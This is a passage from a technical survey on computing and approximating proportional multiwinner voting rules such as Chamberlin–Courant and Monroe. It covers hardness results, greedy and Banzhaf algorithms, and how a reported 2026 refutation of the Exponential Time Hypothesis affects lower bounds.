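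In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) found by AI models. The stronger hypothesis SETH implies ETH, so it is also false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. Both results have computer-checked proofs. Other researchers soon posted simpler arguments, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a further simplification a month later.

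The table shows which claims about exact computation this affects. Here n is the number of voters, m is the number of candidates, and ε is any positive number. The bounds ignore polynomial factors.

| Claim | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe have no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | none |
| The minimum rule for goods has no polynomial-time algorithm with Borda scores | P ≠ NP | none |
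| Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe are not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of seats | FPT ≠ W[2] | none |
| Chamberlin–Courant needs about 2ᵐ steps | SETH | loses its support |
| With d newcomers, it needs about 2ᵈ steps | SETH | loses its support |
| With d newcomers, it has no polynomial-time algorithm once d grows faster than the logarithm of n or m | ETH | loses its support |
| No Thiele rule with unequal weights can be computed in 2^o(m) or 2^o(n) steps | ETH | loses its support |
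| Chamberlin–Courant cannot be computed in (2 − ε)ⁿ steps | Set Cover Conjecture | depends on a separate conjecture |

The algorithms are unaffected, since none of them relied on either hypothesis. The claims that they cannot be improved have lost their support but, as Fortnow points out, may still be true. For example, a direct translation of Chamberlin–Courant into 3-SAT has a variable for every pair of a voter and a candidate. The new algorithm would then take 2^o(nm) steps, which can be far more than 2ᵐ. Similarly, Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because the translation requires too many variables.

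The bound for Thiele rules now has weaker support. Its proof uses elections built from instances of Independent Set on graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges. These instances can be translated into 3-SAT with a number of variables that grows only linearly with the number of vertices, so the new algorithm solves them in fewer steps than the proof assumed necessary. Other elections under these rules may still require exponential time, but proving this would require a different argument.

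The claims that assume FPT ≠ W[2] now deserve a little more caution. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], and therefore FPT ≠ W[2], but it can no longer serve as one of the reasons to believe that assumption. The theorems themselves do not assume ETH.

In practice, the refutation does not make any election easier to count. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

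## Limits on approximating dissatisfaction and the worst-off agent's score

The same committees maximize total satisfaction and minimize total dissatisfaction, so an exact algorithm can use either measure. The choice matters for approximation algorithms. Under Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe, fast algorithms can get close to the greatest total satisfaction, but unless P = NP, none can guarantee total dissatisfaction within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

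### One error on two scales

In the six-voter election, the committee {a, b} achieves 89% of the maximum satisfaction under Chamberlin–Courant but has no finite approximation ratio for dissatisfaction, because the best committee's dissatisfaction is 0. The ratios for satisfaction and dissatisfaction can also differ widely when the minimum dissatisfaction is above 0.

With Borda scores, total satisfaction S and total dissatisfaction D add up to n(m − 1). Let S* be the greatest possible satisfaction and D* the smallest possible dissatisfaction. If an algorithm guarantees S ≥ (1 − ε)S*, then

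D ≤ D* + ε · S*.

The error ε · S* is small compared with S*, but it can be many times D*. Suppose 1,000 voters rank 101 candidates, so 100,000 points are available, and the best committee gets 99,000. Its dissatisfaction is 1,000, and voters get their second choice on average. An algorithm that guarantees 95% of the best satisfaction may return a committee with 94,050 points. That committee has a dissatisfaction of 5,950, almost six times the minimum, and voters get about their seventh choice on average. An algorithm that guarantees at most twice the minimum dissatisfaction would have to reach at least 98,000 points, about 99% of the best satisfaction.

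A guarantee on dissatisfaction can be weaker than one on satisfaction. If even the best committee had more than half the maximum dissatisfaction, an approximation ratio of 2 would guarantee nothing. This cannot happen under Chamberlin–Courant with two or more seats, because even a random committee does better on average. With 10 seats and 101 candidates, a random committee gets about 92% of all available points. A high percentage of total satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found an unusually good committee.

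### What the theorems rule out

Skowron and colleagues prove that, for three of the four objectives, no fast algorithm can achieve a constant approximation ratio. The table shows what would follow if such an algorithm existed.

| Objective | Chamberlin–Courant | Monroe |
|---|---|---|
| Total dissatisfaction | P = NP | P = NP |
| Worst-off voter's dissatisfaction | P = NP | P = NP |
| Worst-off voter's satisfaction | FPT = W[2] (Borda scores) | P = NP |

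The results for dissatisfaction hold for every score that rises with each step down the ballot. The result for the worst-off voter's satisfaction under Monroe holds for every satisfaction score whose values are bounded by a polynomial in the number of candidates. This includes Borda scores but not lexicographic ones. Assigning employees to sport classes is at least as hard, since it contains both rules as special cases.

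These theorems don't cover approval scores, but dissatisfaction is no easier to approximate with them. Procaccia and his co-authors used a covering problem to show that deciding whether a committee can satisfy every voter is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate dissatisfaction within any finite ratio. With Borda scores and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a perfect committee is easy to find when one exists, so the difficult elections must be those where the smallest possible dissatisfaction is low but not zero.

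### Streets, corners and fillers

Vertex Cover, the problem of guarding streets from their corners, provides such elections. In a town with corners w, x, y and z and five streets, two guards are enough if they stand at x and z. To test an algorithm with a claimed ratio of 10, we make each street a voter and each corner a candidate, and give each corner 49 filler candidates of its own. The resulting election has 200 candidates and two seats.

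| Street | Ballot |
|---|---|
| w–x | w, x, the fillers of x, everyone else |
| x–y | x, y, the fillers of y, everyone else |
| y–z | y, z, the fillers of z, everyone else |
| w–z | w, z, the fillers of z, everyone else |
| x–z | x, z, the fillers of z, everyone else |

The committee {x, z} gives two voters their first choice and three their second, for a total dissatisfaction of 3. The committee {w, y} leaves the street x–z without a guard, so that street's voter has her best representative in 52nd place or lower, which adds at least 51 to the total. An algorithm with ratio 10 must return a total of at most 30, so it must represent every voter by a corner at an end of her street or by one of that corner's fillers. Replacing each elected filler with its corner then gives a correct placement of the guards.

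If we add a sixth street from w to y and give each corner 59 fillers, two guards can no longer cover the town, and every committee has a dissatisfaction of at least 61. In general, if K guards suffice for n streets, the lowest total dissatisfaction is at most n, so the algorithm must return a committee with a total of at most 10n. If they do not suffice, every committee's total exceeds 10n. The algorithm would therefore solve Vertex Cover. A ratio of 1,000 requires more fillers, but their number still grows polynomially with the size of the town. The same construction works for other dissatisfaction scores that depend only on a candidate's position counted from the top, because adding fillers doesn't change the dissatisfaction of getting a second choice.

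The mistake hardly affects total satisfaction. Even if voter x–z ranks w and y last, {w, y} scores 796 points, which is 80% of the 992 points for {x, z}. In a town with thousands of streets, one neglected voter would make almost no difference to the percentage.

The construction depends on the fact that voters with the same first choice can rank another candidate very differently. The voters x–y and x–z both rank x first, but one ranks y second and the other ranks it below 50 other candidates. If dissatisfaction were the distance to one's representative, two voters who both lived at x would be equally far from y. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, note that constant-factor algorithms exist for minimising total distance. Assuming that the rankings come from distances doesn't help, because every collection of rankings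 fits some set of distances.

The problem also becomes easier when a voter's other representatives count. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for the best, second-best and later members, a constant-factor approximation algorithm exists even for arbitrary dissatisfaction values. Munagala and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Chamberlin–Courant to the drop in weight from 1 for the best member to 0 for the next. The difficulty therefore comes from combining dissatisfaction with rank scores and a single representative, rather than from minimising dissatisfaction in general.

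### Equal groups and the worst-off voter

Skowron and colleagues reuse the covering puzzle with three-point sets for total dissatisfaction under Monroe's rule, placing each filler near the top of at most two ballots. Since every member must represent three voters, electing a filler leaves at least one voter with a very low choice, and only an exact cover avoids this. The result still holds if the algorithm may exceed the number of seats, and depart from equal group sizes, by any constant factor.

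When only the worst-off voter counts, one neglected voter determines the result, so the proofs need fewer fillers. In the town with five streets and a ratio of 10, each corner needs 9 fillers instead of 49. If two guards are enough, no voter's dissatisfaction exceeds 1, and otherwise at least one voter has a dissatisfaction of 11 or more.

Measuring the worst-off voter by satisfaction requires a different argument, because even a low-ranked candidate may give a voter a high score when there are many candidates. Under Monroe's rule, the proof creates a shortage of places. For example, the puzzle might have six points and the sets a = {1, 2, 3}, b = {3, 4, 5} and c = {4, 5, 6}. The construction then adds 100 fillers and 300 extra voters, three for each filler, with 102 seats to fill. The extra voters rank their own filler first, then the other fillers, then the sets. The six original voters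 rank the sets that contain their point first, then the fillers, then the remaining sets.

Electing a, c and all the fillers gives everyone a first or second choice, so the worst-off voter has at least 101 points. If c were {1, 5, 6}, there would be no exact cover, so one of the original voters would have to accept a set that doesn't contain her element or take a place with a filler, which would push one of the extra voters onto a set. Either way, somebody would have at most 2 points. An algorithm that guaranteed at least a fiftieth of the best possible minimum score could therefore tell the two cases apart.

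Chamberlin–Courant has no such shortage, since one member can represent any number of voters. The proof instead makes many copies of each voter, with the fillers in different orders, so that for any K fillers, some copy ranks all of them near the bottom. Fillers alone cannot satisfy every copy, so a committee that does must give a solution to a Set Cover problem. The number of copies grows exponentially with K, so the conclusion is FPT = W[2] and not P = NP. For a ratio of 1/2 and ten seats, the construction needs about 848 million copies of each voter.

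Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The upper half of each ballot contains at least half the candidates, so some candidate is in the upper half for at least half the voters. A committee can be built by electing that candidate, setting those voters aside and repeating. With 1,000 voters, at most 500 remain after the first seat, 250 after the second and none after the tenth. Ten seats are enough to give everyone a representative from the upper half of their ballot, which guarantees at least half of the best possible minimum. This argument fails under Monroe's rule because a popular candidate can represent only one group of limited size.

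The halving argument also explains why hardness is unlikely to be provable from P ≠ NP alone. A ratio of 1/2 can be hard to achieve only if the number of seats is at most about the logarithm of the number of voters. Then trying every committee takes about m^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. If the approximation problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP could be solved with a running time of this kind.

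FPT ≠ W[2] is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed one reason to believe it. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), a version of the hypothesis that rules out any single subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class inside W[1]. The algorithms of October 2026 refute this version, so M[1] equals FPT. W[1] and W[2] may still be larger than FPT, and the theorem about the worst-off voter needs only FPT ≠ W[2].

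### No better than a committee drawn by lot

The theorems so far rule out constant ratios, but they leave open what average rank a fast algorithm can achieve. Munagala and colleagues compare algorithms with a committee drawn at random. If 9 of 99 candidates win seats by lot, they split the other 90 into ten groups on each ballot, with 9 candidates per group on average. A voter's best representative is therefore in tenth place on average. With m candidates and K seats, the average rank is

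(m + 1)/(K + 1).

Some committee always does at least as well as this average. If every possible ranking occurs equally often, all committees have exactly this average, so none does better.

Munagala and colleagues prove that fast algorithms may be unable to find a much better committee even when one exists. Unless ZPP = NP, no fast algorithm can distinguish elections in which every committee has an average rank of about (m + 1)/(K + 1) or worse from elections in which the best average rank is about the square root of that number. The square root can be replaced by any fixed power between 0 and 1. An algorithm that reliably beat the lottery by a clear margin whenever a far better committee existed would distinguish the two kinds of election. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in polynomial time on average, so ZPP ≠ NP is a slightly stronger assumption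 than P ≠ NP.

Ranks here start at 1, so the average rank is the average dissatisfaction plus 1. The problem is still hard to approximate even though a perfect committee has an average rank of 1, so the hardness does not come from dividing by numbers close to zero.

The proof starts from a covering problem in which each set contains a fraction 1/K of the elements. Feige's work implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which some K sets cover every element from cases in which no K sets cover more than three quarters of them. Each element becomes a large group of voters, and each set becomes a candidate. Each voter ranks the sets that contain their element first, then a large number of filler candidates in an independent random order, and then all other sets.

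If K sets cover every element, electing the corresponding candidates gives every voter a representative near the top of their ranking. Otherwise, some voters are represented by filler candidates. The table shows what different committees can achieve with 100 seats. A random committee of that size gives voters a representative with an average rank of about m/101.

| Sets elected | Fillers elected | Voters without a set, at least | Their average rank, about | Average over all voters, at least about |
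|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25% | m | m/4 |
| 90 | 10 | 25% | m/11 | m/44 |
| 75 | 25 | 25% | m/26 | m/104 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | m/51 | m/102 |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | m/101 | m/101 |

Electing more sets covers more voters but leaves fewer fillers for the voters whom the sets miss. No mixture does noticeably better than the lottery, and the differences of a few percent disappear as K grows. The random orders could by chance favour some group of fillers, but with enough voters this happens less than half the time. The theorem assumes ZPP ≠ NP instead of P ≠ NP because the proof uses these random orders.

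It also follows that no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than a share 1 − 1/(K + 1) of the best total satisfaction for every number of seats K, again unless ZPP = NP. Fast algorithms already reach this share and an average rank of (m + 1)/(K + 1), so little room for improvement remains on either scale.

### Hard cases and ordinary elections

These theorems don't rule out fast exact algorithms in special cases, such as elections with very few seats or, under Chamberlin–Courant, single-peaked preferences. The hard elections are also unusual. The town with five streets has 40 candidates per voter. The construction by Munagala and colleagues has far more voters than candidates, but it mixes a few excellent candidates with many fillers on whom the voters show no agreement. Each voter ranks the excellent candidates either at the very top or at the very bottom. In real electorates, people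 who agree about one politician tend to agree about others, and an algorithm can exploit that pattern.

In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) measured dissatisfaction ratios for Chamberlin–Courant in simulated elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. One of their algorithms adds the most useful candidate at each step, and the other starts with all the candidates and removes the least useful. Average ratios were mostly between 1 and 1.27. With completely random ballots, they were 1.14 and 1.17 for the two algorithms. Such ballots resemble the fillers in the hard construction, but no excellent committee is hidden among them, so the algorithms' committees are not much worse than the best one.

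The exception was the urn model, in which each ballot already drawn becomes more likely to appear again. Here the algorithm that adds candidates had an average ratio of 2.38, compared with 1.19 for the one that removes them. This is probably because repeated ballots form blocs. A committee with each large bloc's favourite has very low dissatisfaction, so even a modest error is large relative to the best total. Szufa and colleagues left out elections with a perfect committee, since these are easy to recognise and solve. Their results suggest that very high ratios are unusual, but averages over simulated elections cannot rule them out for a particular parliament.

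Despite these theorems, election officials can still check how close a committee is to the best one in a particular election. Solving the fractional version of the integer program for Chamberlin–Courant or Monroe quickly gives a lower bound on the total dissatisfaction of any committee. If this bound is 900 and an algorithm has found a committee with a total of 1,000, that committee's dissatisfaction is at most about 11% above the minimum. In a hard election, the bound may be far too low to give a useful guarantee.

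## Algorithms that approximate total satisfaction

Of the four objectives, only total satisfaction has fast algorithms with good guarantees. The simplest fills the seats one at a time. Lu and Boutilier proposed it in *Budgeted Social Choice* for choosing a few options to recommend to a varied population. Szufa and colleagues credit them with its first explicit use for Chamberlin–Courant.

### Filling one seat at a time

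Lu and Boutilier's greedy algorithm starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate that raises total satisfaction the most. The earlier example in which Chamberlin–Courant drops a winner when a seat is added has four ballots: a, c, b, d; b, c, a, d; a, c, d, b; and b, c, d, a. The algorithm gives c the first seat because c alone is worth 8 points, while a and b are worth 7 each. Adding a or b then raises the total to 10, which is 83% of the 12 points for the best committee, {a, b}. The algorithm cannot reach {a, b} because it never removes a member.

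A general guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Candidate a is worth 7 points on its own but adds only 2 to a committee that contains c. A new member helps a voter only if she prefers it to her current representative, and a larger committee already gives her a representative at least as good. Mathematicians call a function f submodular if, whenever committee S is part of committee T and x is outside T,

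f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

Suppose the committee so far is g points short of the best committee of K members. Adding all K of those members would close the gap. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least g, so at least one of them would add g/K or more. The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/K of the gap. After K steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of the best total, which is always below 1/e. The algorithm therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total, and 75% when there are two seats.

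Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this for all submodular functions that never decrease. The argument does not depend on how much the score drops from one place to the next, so it holds for every positional satisfaction score. It also covers many rules that count more than one representative per voter. For approval ballots, *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* (2025) proves that a voter's satisfaction has diminishing returns exactly when the weights on her first, second and later approved members never increase.

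A guarantee of 63% of the best possible total is weak for Borda scores. With 101 candidates, it allows an outcome where voters get about their 38th choice on average when all of them could have had their first.

### The greedy algorithm under Monroe's rule

Under Monroe's rule, a new member may take voters from one colleague, who then takes voters from another, so diminishing returns are less obvious. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* (2013) extended the greedy algorithm to this case and proved the same ratio of 1 − 1/e, the first guarantee for Monroe's rule that covers every positional score. At each step, the algorithm tries adding each remaining candidate and finds the best assignment with at most n/K voters per member. Voters not yet assigned to a member count for 0 points.

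The proof treats each committee member as n/K separate places, each for one voter. It shows by induction on the number of voters that an extra place with a given candidate never adds more to total satisfaction when there are many other places than when there are few. Adding a member just adds n/K places, so the committee's total satisfaction is also submodular.

This argument also works when candidates have different numbers of places, as the sport classes do. The greedy algorithm therefore still guarantees an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e, provided that employees may go without a class and contribute 0 points. If everyone must get a class, the algorithm could choose K popular classes that together have too few places.

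The disadvantage is speed. To fill 460 seats from 6,000 candidates, the algorithm would have to solve more than 2.6 million network-flow problems.

### Why rankings allow more than approvals

With approval ballots, Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters who approve at least one committee member. Feige's work on covering problems implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of this maximum unless P = NP. The greedy algorithm achieves this fraction, so its guarantee is the best possible. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) shows that deciding whether the greedy algorithm elects a given candidate is P-hard, which is evidence that parallel processing would not speed it up much.

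The limit is less severe for rules that give some weight to later members. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) describes a 2020 result that the ratio depends on a voter's expected contribution when the number of elected candidates she approves follows a Poisson distribution. If that number averages 1, the voter approves at least one member with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which matches the limit for Chamberlin–Courant. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the expected contribution is about 0.80.

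Borda scores allow better approximation guarantees than approval scores because even a random committee tends to score well. If a voter approves two of 100 candidates, a random committee of ten will probably include neither. But if she ranks all 100, the ten members will usually be spread across her ranking, so at least one is likely to be near the top.

Munagala and colleagues use a circle to derive the average place of her best representative in a random committee, (m + 1)/(K + 1):

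1. Mark m + 1 points on the circle and choose K + 1 of them at random.
2. Pick one of the chosen points at random as the start, and number the other m points clockwise from 1 to m. The K remaining chosen points are a random set of places on the ballot.
3. The chosen points divide the circle into K + 1 arcs, whose lengths add up to m + 1. By symmetry, all arcs have the same expected length, (m + 1)/(K + 1).
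4. The length of the first arc is the place of the voter's best representative, so its expected value is (m + 1)/(K + 1).

With four candidates and two seats, the formula gives 5/3. Of the six possible committees, three contain the voter's first choice, two have her second choice as their best member, and one has her third. Her best member's average rank is therefore (3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3)/6 = 10/6 = 5/3. The six-voter election agrees with this result. Its six committees have Chamberlin–Courant totals of 16, 17, 18, 12, 13 and 8, which average 14, or 7/3 = 4 − 5/3 points per voter.

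A random committee with K seats gives voters, on average, at least K/(K + 1) of the total points they would have if everyone got their first choice. With ten seats, this is 91%, far above the 63% guarantee that follows from diminishing returns.

### Algorithm A for Monroe's rule

Evenly spread places also help under Monroe's rule, although each member can represent only n/K voters. Skowron and colleagues analyse a simple procedure, Algorithm A, for Borda scores:

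1. For each remaining candidate, find the n/K unassigned voters who rank it highest, and add up the points they would get from it.
2. Elect the candidate with the highest sum and assign those voters to it.
3. Repeat until all K seats are full.

Suppose 1,000 voters fill ten seats from 100 candidates. Their top-ten lists contain 10,000 entries shared among 100 candidates, so at least one candidate appears on at least 100 lists. Assigning 100 of those voters to that candidate gives each voter at least 90 points.

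After five rounds, 500 voters and 95 candidates remain. Each remaining voter's top 24 places contain at least 19 unelected candidates, for a total of at least 9,500 entries. Some candidate again appears at least 100 times, so the next 100 voters get at least 76 points each. The argument gives no guarantee for the last round, because the remaining voters may all dislike every remaining candidate.

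For the general case, suppose i members already have their voters. The same pigeonhole argument guarantees each voter in the next group at least

m − i − ⌈(m − i)/(K − i)⌉ points.

Adding up all K rounds gives an approximation ratio of at least

1 − (K − 1)/(2(m − 1)) − H_K/K, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The first loss, (K − 1)/(2(m − 1)), arises because earlier winners have no places left for more voters. The second, H_K/K, arises because the pool of voters shrinks, so the algorithm has to go further down their ballots to find n/K of them who like the same candidate.

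In Polish parliamentary elections, about 6,000 candidates compete for 460 seats. With these numbers, the two loss terms are 0.038 and 0.015, so the guarantee is about 0.947. Skowron and colleagues give about 0.96, which leaves out the 0.015 term.

The proof compares Algorithm A with an ideal in which every voter gets a first choice, even though this may be impossible. The algorithm therefore guarantees Polish voters about 94.7% of all conceivable points, whatever their rankings. Skowron and colleagues see this as an argument for Monroe's rule itself. However, if all voters submit the same ranking, even the best assignment must give equal groups of voters their first through Kth choices, which loses exactly (K − 1)/(2(m − 1)) of the ideal. Proving a better ratio would therefore require a better estimate of what the best committee can achieve.

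With few seats, H_K/K is large. It is 0.61 for three seats, for example. In such cases one can score every committee instead.

### Sampling when most candidates win

Algorithm A's guarantee falls towards 1/2 as the number of seats, K, approaches the number of candidates. Skowron and colleagues handle this case by drawing K candidates at random and matching the voters to them optimally.

Let x = K/m be the share of candidates who win. Each member of the best committee is in the random draw with probability x, so on average a share x of the voters can keep the representatives they would have in the best assignment. The others can take random places with the remaining members, which gives them a little less than half the maximum score on average. For large elections, the expected ratio is about

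(1 + x − x² + x³)/2.

Algorithm A guarantees a ratio of about 1 − x/2 when there are many seats. This equals the sampling method's guarantee at x ≈ 0.57, where both are about 0.715. Running both methods and keeping the better result therefore guarantees a ratio of 0.715 − ε for any ε > 0, with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. A single random draw can give a poor result, so the sampling method needs many draws. According to the bound in the proof, about 1,200 draws are enough for 200 seats, ε = 0.1 and a probability of 99%.

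The 0.715 figure applies to elections in which more than half the candidates win. When only a tenth of them win and there are many seats, Algorithm A guarantees close to 0.95.

Skowron and colleagues also describe two refinements of Algorithm A. Algorithm B keeps its committee but reassigns the voters by network flow. Algorithm C carries several partial committees forward at each step instead of one, so an early choice that looks slightly worse can still end up in the final committee. Neither can do worse than Algorithm A if Algorithm A's committee is included in the comparison, but neither has a better proven approximation ratio.

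As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a PTAS for Monroe's rule, or an approximation ratio above 1 − 1/e for general capacities. The hardness theorems for Monroe's rule concern dissatisfaction and the worst-off voter, so they do not rule out a PTAS for total satisfaction. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (2019) still lists Algorithm A's original bound.

### Algorithm P and a PTAS for Chamberlin–Courant

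Chamberlin–Courant is easier to approximate because a popular member can represent any number of voters. Skowron and colleagues' Algorithm P chooses a cutoff x and treats a candidate as acceptable to a voter if she ranks it in her top x. It repeatedly elects the candidate acceptable to the most voters who don't yet have an acceptable member, then assigns every voter her favourite member of the committee.

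At each step, the voters still waiting have x acceptable candidates each, none of them elected. An average remaining candidate is therefore acceptable to at least a share x/m of these voters, and the best candidate to at least as many. After K steps, the share still waiting is at most

(1 − x/m)ᴷ ≤ e^(−Kx/m).

Each voter who gets an acceptable member receives at least m − x points, where x is the number of candidates each voter counts as acceptable. Increasing x leaves fewer voters without an acceptable member but lowers this guarantee. Skowron and colleagues balance the two losses by setting x = m · w(K)/K, where w(K) is the solution of w(K) · e^(w(K)) = K. Each loss is then at most w(K)/K, so the approximation ratio is at least 1 − 2w(K)/K.

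For the 460-seat Polish parliament, w(460) is about 4.6, the cutoff is about 60 places, and the guarantee is 98%. With ten seats, the guarantee is only 65%.

Since w(K)/K approaches 0 as K grows, Algorithm P comes within any chosen margin of the optimum once there are enough seats. With fewer seats, one can check every committee in polynomial time, so the two methods together form a PTAS. This PTAS is of little practical use, since a margin of 10% would require checking every committee whenever there are fewer than 60 seats. *Map of Elections* (2024) uses a variant of Algorithm P, RangingCC, which tries different cutoffs and keeps the best committee it finds.

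Despite the hardness results for the worst-off voter, the same idea gives individual voters a limited guarantee. If a small share δ of the voters is allowed to do badly, a cutoff of m · ln(1/δ)/K is enough for everyone else. With 30 seats, Algorithm P can give at least 95% of voters a representative from the top tenth of their ballots. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%, so an egalitarian may find it unsatisfactory.

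### How much of the ballot voters must fill in

Algorithms A and P use mainly the upper part of each ballot, so they can work with truncated ballots, on which voters rank only their top choices. If each voter ranks Q candidates and Q is no larger than the usual cutoff, Algorithm P guarantees a ratio of

((m − Q)/(m − 1)) · (1 − e^(−QK/m)).

With 460 seats and 6,000 candidates, ranking 31 candidates, or about 0.5% of them, guarantees 90% of the ideal total under Chamberlin–Courant. Under Monroe's rule, Skowron and colleagues calculate that Algorithm A needs voters to rank about 8.7%, or more than 500 candidates, for the same guarantee. Late in the count, a voter's first few hundred choices may all have been assigned as many other voters as they can represent, so a short ballot may list nobody who can still represent her.

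Asking people to rank 500 candidates is unrealistic, but the calculation assumes the worst possible rankings. The number of seats also limits the guarantee. With ten seats and many candidates, the formula for Algorithm P gives a guarantee of at most about 69%, however many names the voters rank.

### A better analysis of the greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant performs much better with Borda scores than the 63% bound suggested. Munagala and colleagues proved in 2021 that its approximation ratio is at least 1 − 2/(K + 1).

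The older proof compares the next candidate with the members of the best committee. The new one compares it with the average of all remaining candidates. Suppose a voter's current representative is in place r. Adding the candidate directly above it would improve her result by one place, the next by two, and so on up to r − 1 for her first choice. Over all remaining candidates, her possible gains add up to

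1 + 2 + … + (r − 1) = r(r − 1)/2.

The best candidate must gain at least as much as the average one. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, an average place of R will fall by at least about R²/(2(m + 1)) at the next step. Progress is therefore fast while voters are badly represented. If the average place is 2(m + 1)/K before a step, it is at most

2(m + 1)/K − 2(m + 1)/K² ≤ 2(m + 1)/(K + 1)

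afterwards. Repeating this step shows that the average place is never more than twice that of a random committee. The argument would fail with approval ballots, where a dissatisfied voter may approve only one of a thousand candidates, so the average candidate would hardly help her.

The factor of two is almost exact, since Munagala and colleagues construct elections in which the greedy algorithm's average place is more than 1.962 times the random average. They arrange the voters in a circle and the candidates along a spiral. Each candidate appeals to a small group of neighbouring voters, who find someone they like better on each successive turn of the spiral. The algorithm elects these candidates in order, so later members make most of the earlier ones redundant.

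### The Banzhaf algorithm

In every election, the Banzhaf algorithm achieves at least as much total satisfaction as a random committee does on average. Like the greedy algorithm, it adds one candidate at a time, but it chooses the one that gives the highest expected final total if the remaining seats are filled at random. It is named after a measure of voting power because Faliszewski, Lackner and their co-authors first derived it by treating candidates as players in a cooperative game.

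With the four ballots and two seats, the algorithm first averages the totals of all committees that contain a given candidate:

| First member | Totals with each possible partner | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a | 12, 10, 8 | 10 |
| b | 12, 10, 8 | 10 |
| c | 10, 10, 8 | 9.33 |
| d | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

It therefore starts with a or b and then adds the other, which gives the best committee. The greedy algorithm starts with c because it ignores the second seat.

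When all K seats are empty, the expected average place is (m + 1)/(K + 1). This is an average over the possible choices for the first seat, so at least one choice does not raise it. The same is true for every later seat. Once all the seats are full, the expected average place equals the actual one, so the committee's average place is at most (m + 1)/(K + 1). This guarantees a ratio of at least 1 − 1/(K + 1).

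The table shows the guarantees for Chamberlin–Courant with Borda scores. The last column gives the smallest committee for which each formula guarantees 90%.

| Algorithm | 10 seats | 50 seats | 100 seats | 460 seats | Seats needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, older analysis | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | never |
| Algorithm P | 65.1% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 60 |
| Greedy, 2021 analysis | 81.8% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 19 |
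| Banzhaf | 90.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 9 |

Assuming ZPP ≠ NP, the hardness results limit the ratio that a fast algorithm can guarantee if it must handle any number of seats, and Banzhaf's ratio matches that limit. This is consistent with the existence of a PTAS because the limit approaches 1 as K grows. To come within 10% of the optimum, one can use the Banzhaf algorithm for nine or more seats and check every possible committee for eight or fewer. To come within 1%, one would have to check every possible committee for up to 98 seats, which takes polynomial time but which no computer could do for a large election.

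### The price of keeping earlier winners

The greedy algorithm is committee monotone because it never removes a member. The Banzhaf algorithm is not committee monotone, since with the four ballots it elects c when there is one seat but a and b when there are two.

Munagala and colleagues prove that no committee-monotone algorithm can always match the random average. In their election, all voters rank the candidates of one type, X, in the middle of the ballot, between 37.7% and 55.2% of the way down. Candidates of type Y fill the places above and below. Within each type, the candidates appear in every possible order equally often. With many candidates, the average places are:

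| Committee | Average place, as a share of the ballot | Compared with the random average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 46.5% | 0.929 |
| Y | 50.8% | 1.015 |
| X and X | 43.5% | 1.306 |
| X and Y | 33.8% | 1.015 |
| Y and Y | 32.7% | 0.980 |

For one seat, X is better because no voter ranks it very low. For two seats, a pair of Y candidates is better because each voter probably ranks at least one of them near the top. An algorithm that keeps its first winner must exceed the random average by about 1.5% with either one seat or two.

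This proven loss is small, and it may be acceptable where dropping an earlier winner would seem unfair. But the theorem leaves a wide gap between the unavoidable loss of 1.5% and the greedy algorithm's worst-case loss of nearly 100%.

### High totals and large groups

As the test of solid coalitions showed, the committee with the highest total can leave out a large group's favourite, and so can the committees that the approximation algorithms elect. Suppose voters fill nine seats from 100 candidates. A third of them rank x first and y second, another third rank y first and x last, and the rest put both at the bottom. The other 98 candidates appear in every possible order equally often. The best Chamberlin–Courant committee consists of y and eight of these 98. The greedy and Banzhaf algorithms also elect y and eight of the 98, leaving out x.

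Candidate x gets no seat, although a third of the voters, enough for three of the nine seats, rank x first. These voters already have their second choice on the committee, so electing x would improve their result by only one place. Electing an eighth member from the large group of other candidates helps the last third of voters more than electing x would help the voters who rank x first.

Munagala and colleagues show that protecting such groups also ensures a fairly good total. If, for every candidate outside the committee, fewer than α · n/K voters prefer that candidate to all the members, then the average place is at most α(m + 1)/K. A committee with α = 16 always exists, and a fast algorithm can find one, but with α this large the bound guarantees little for small committees.

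### When several members represent each voter

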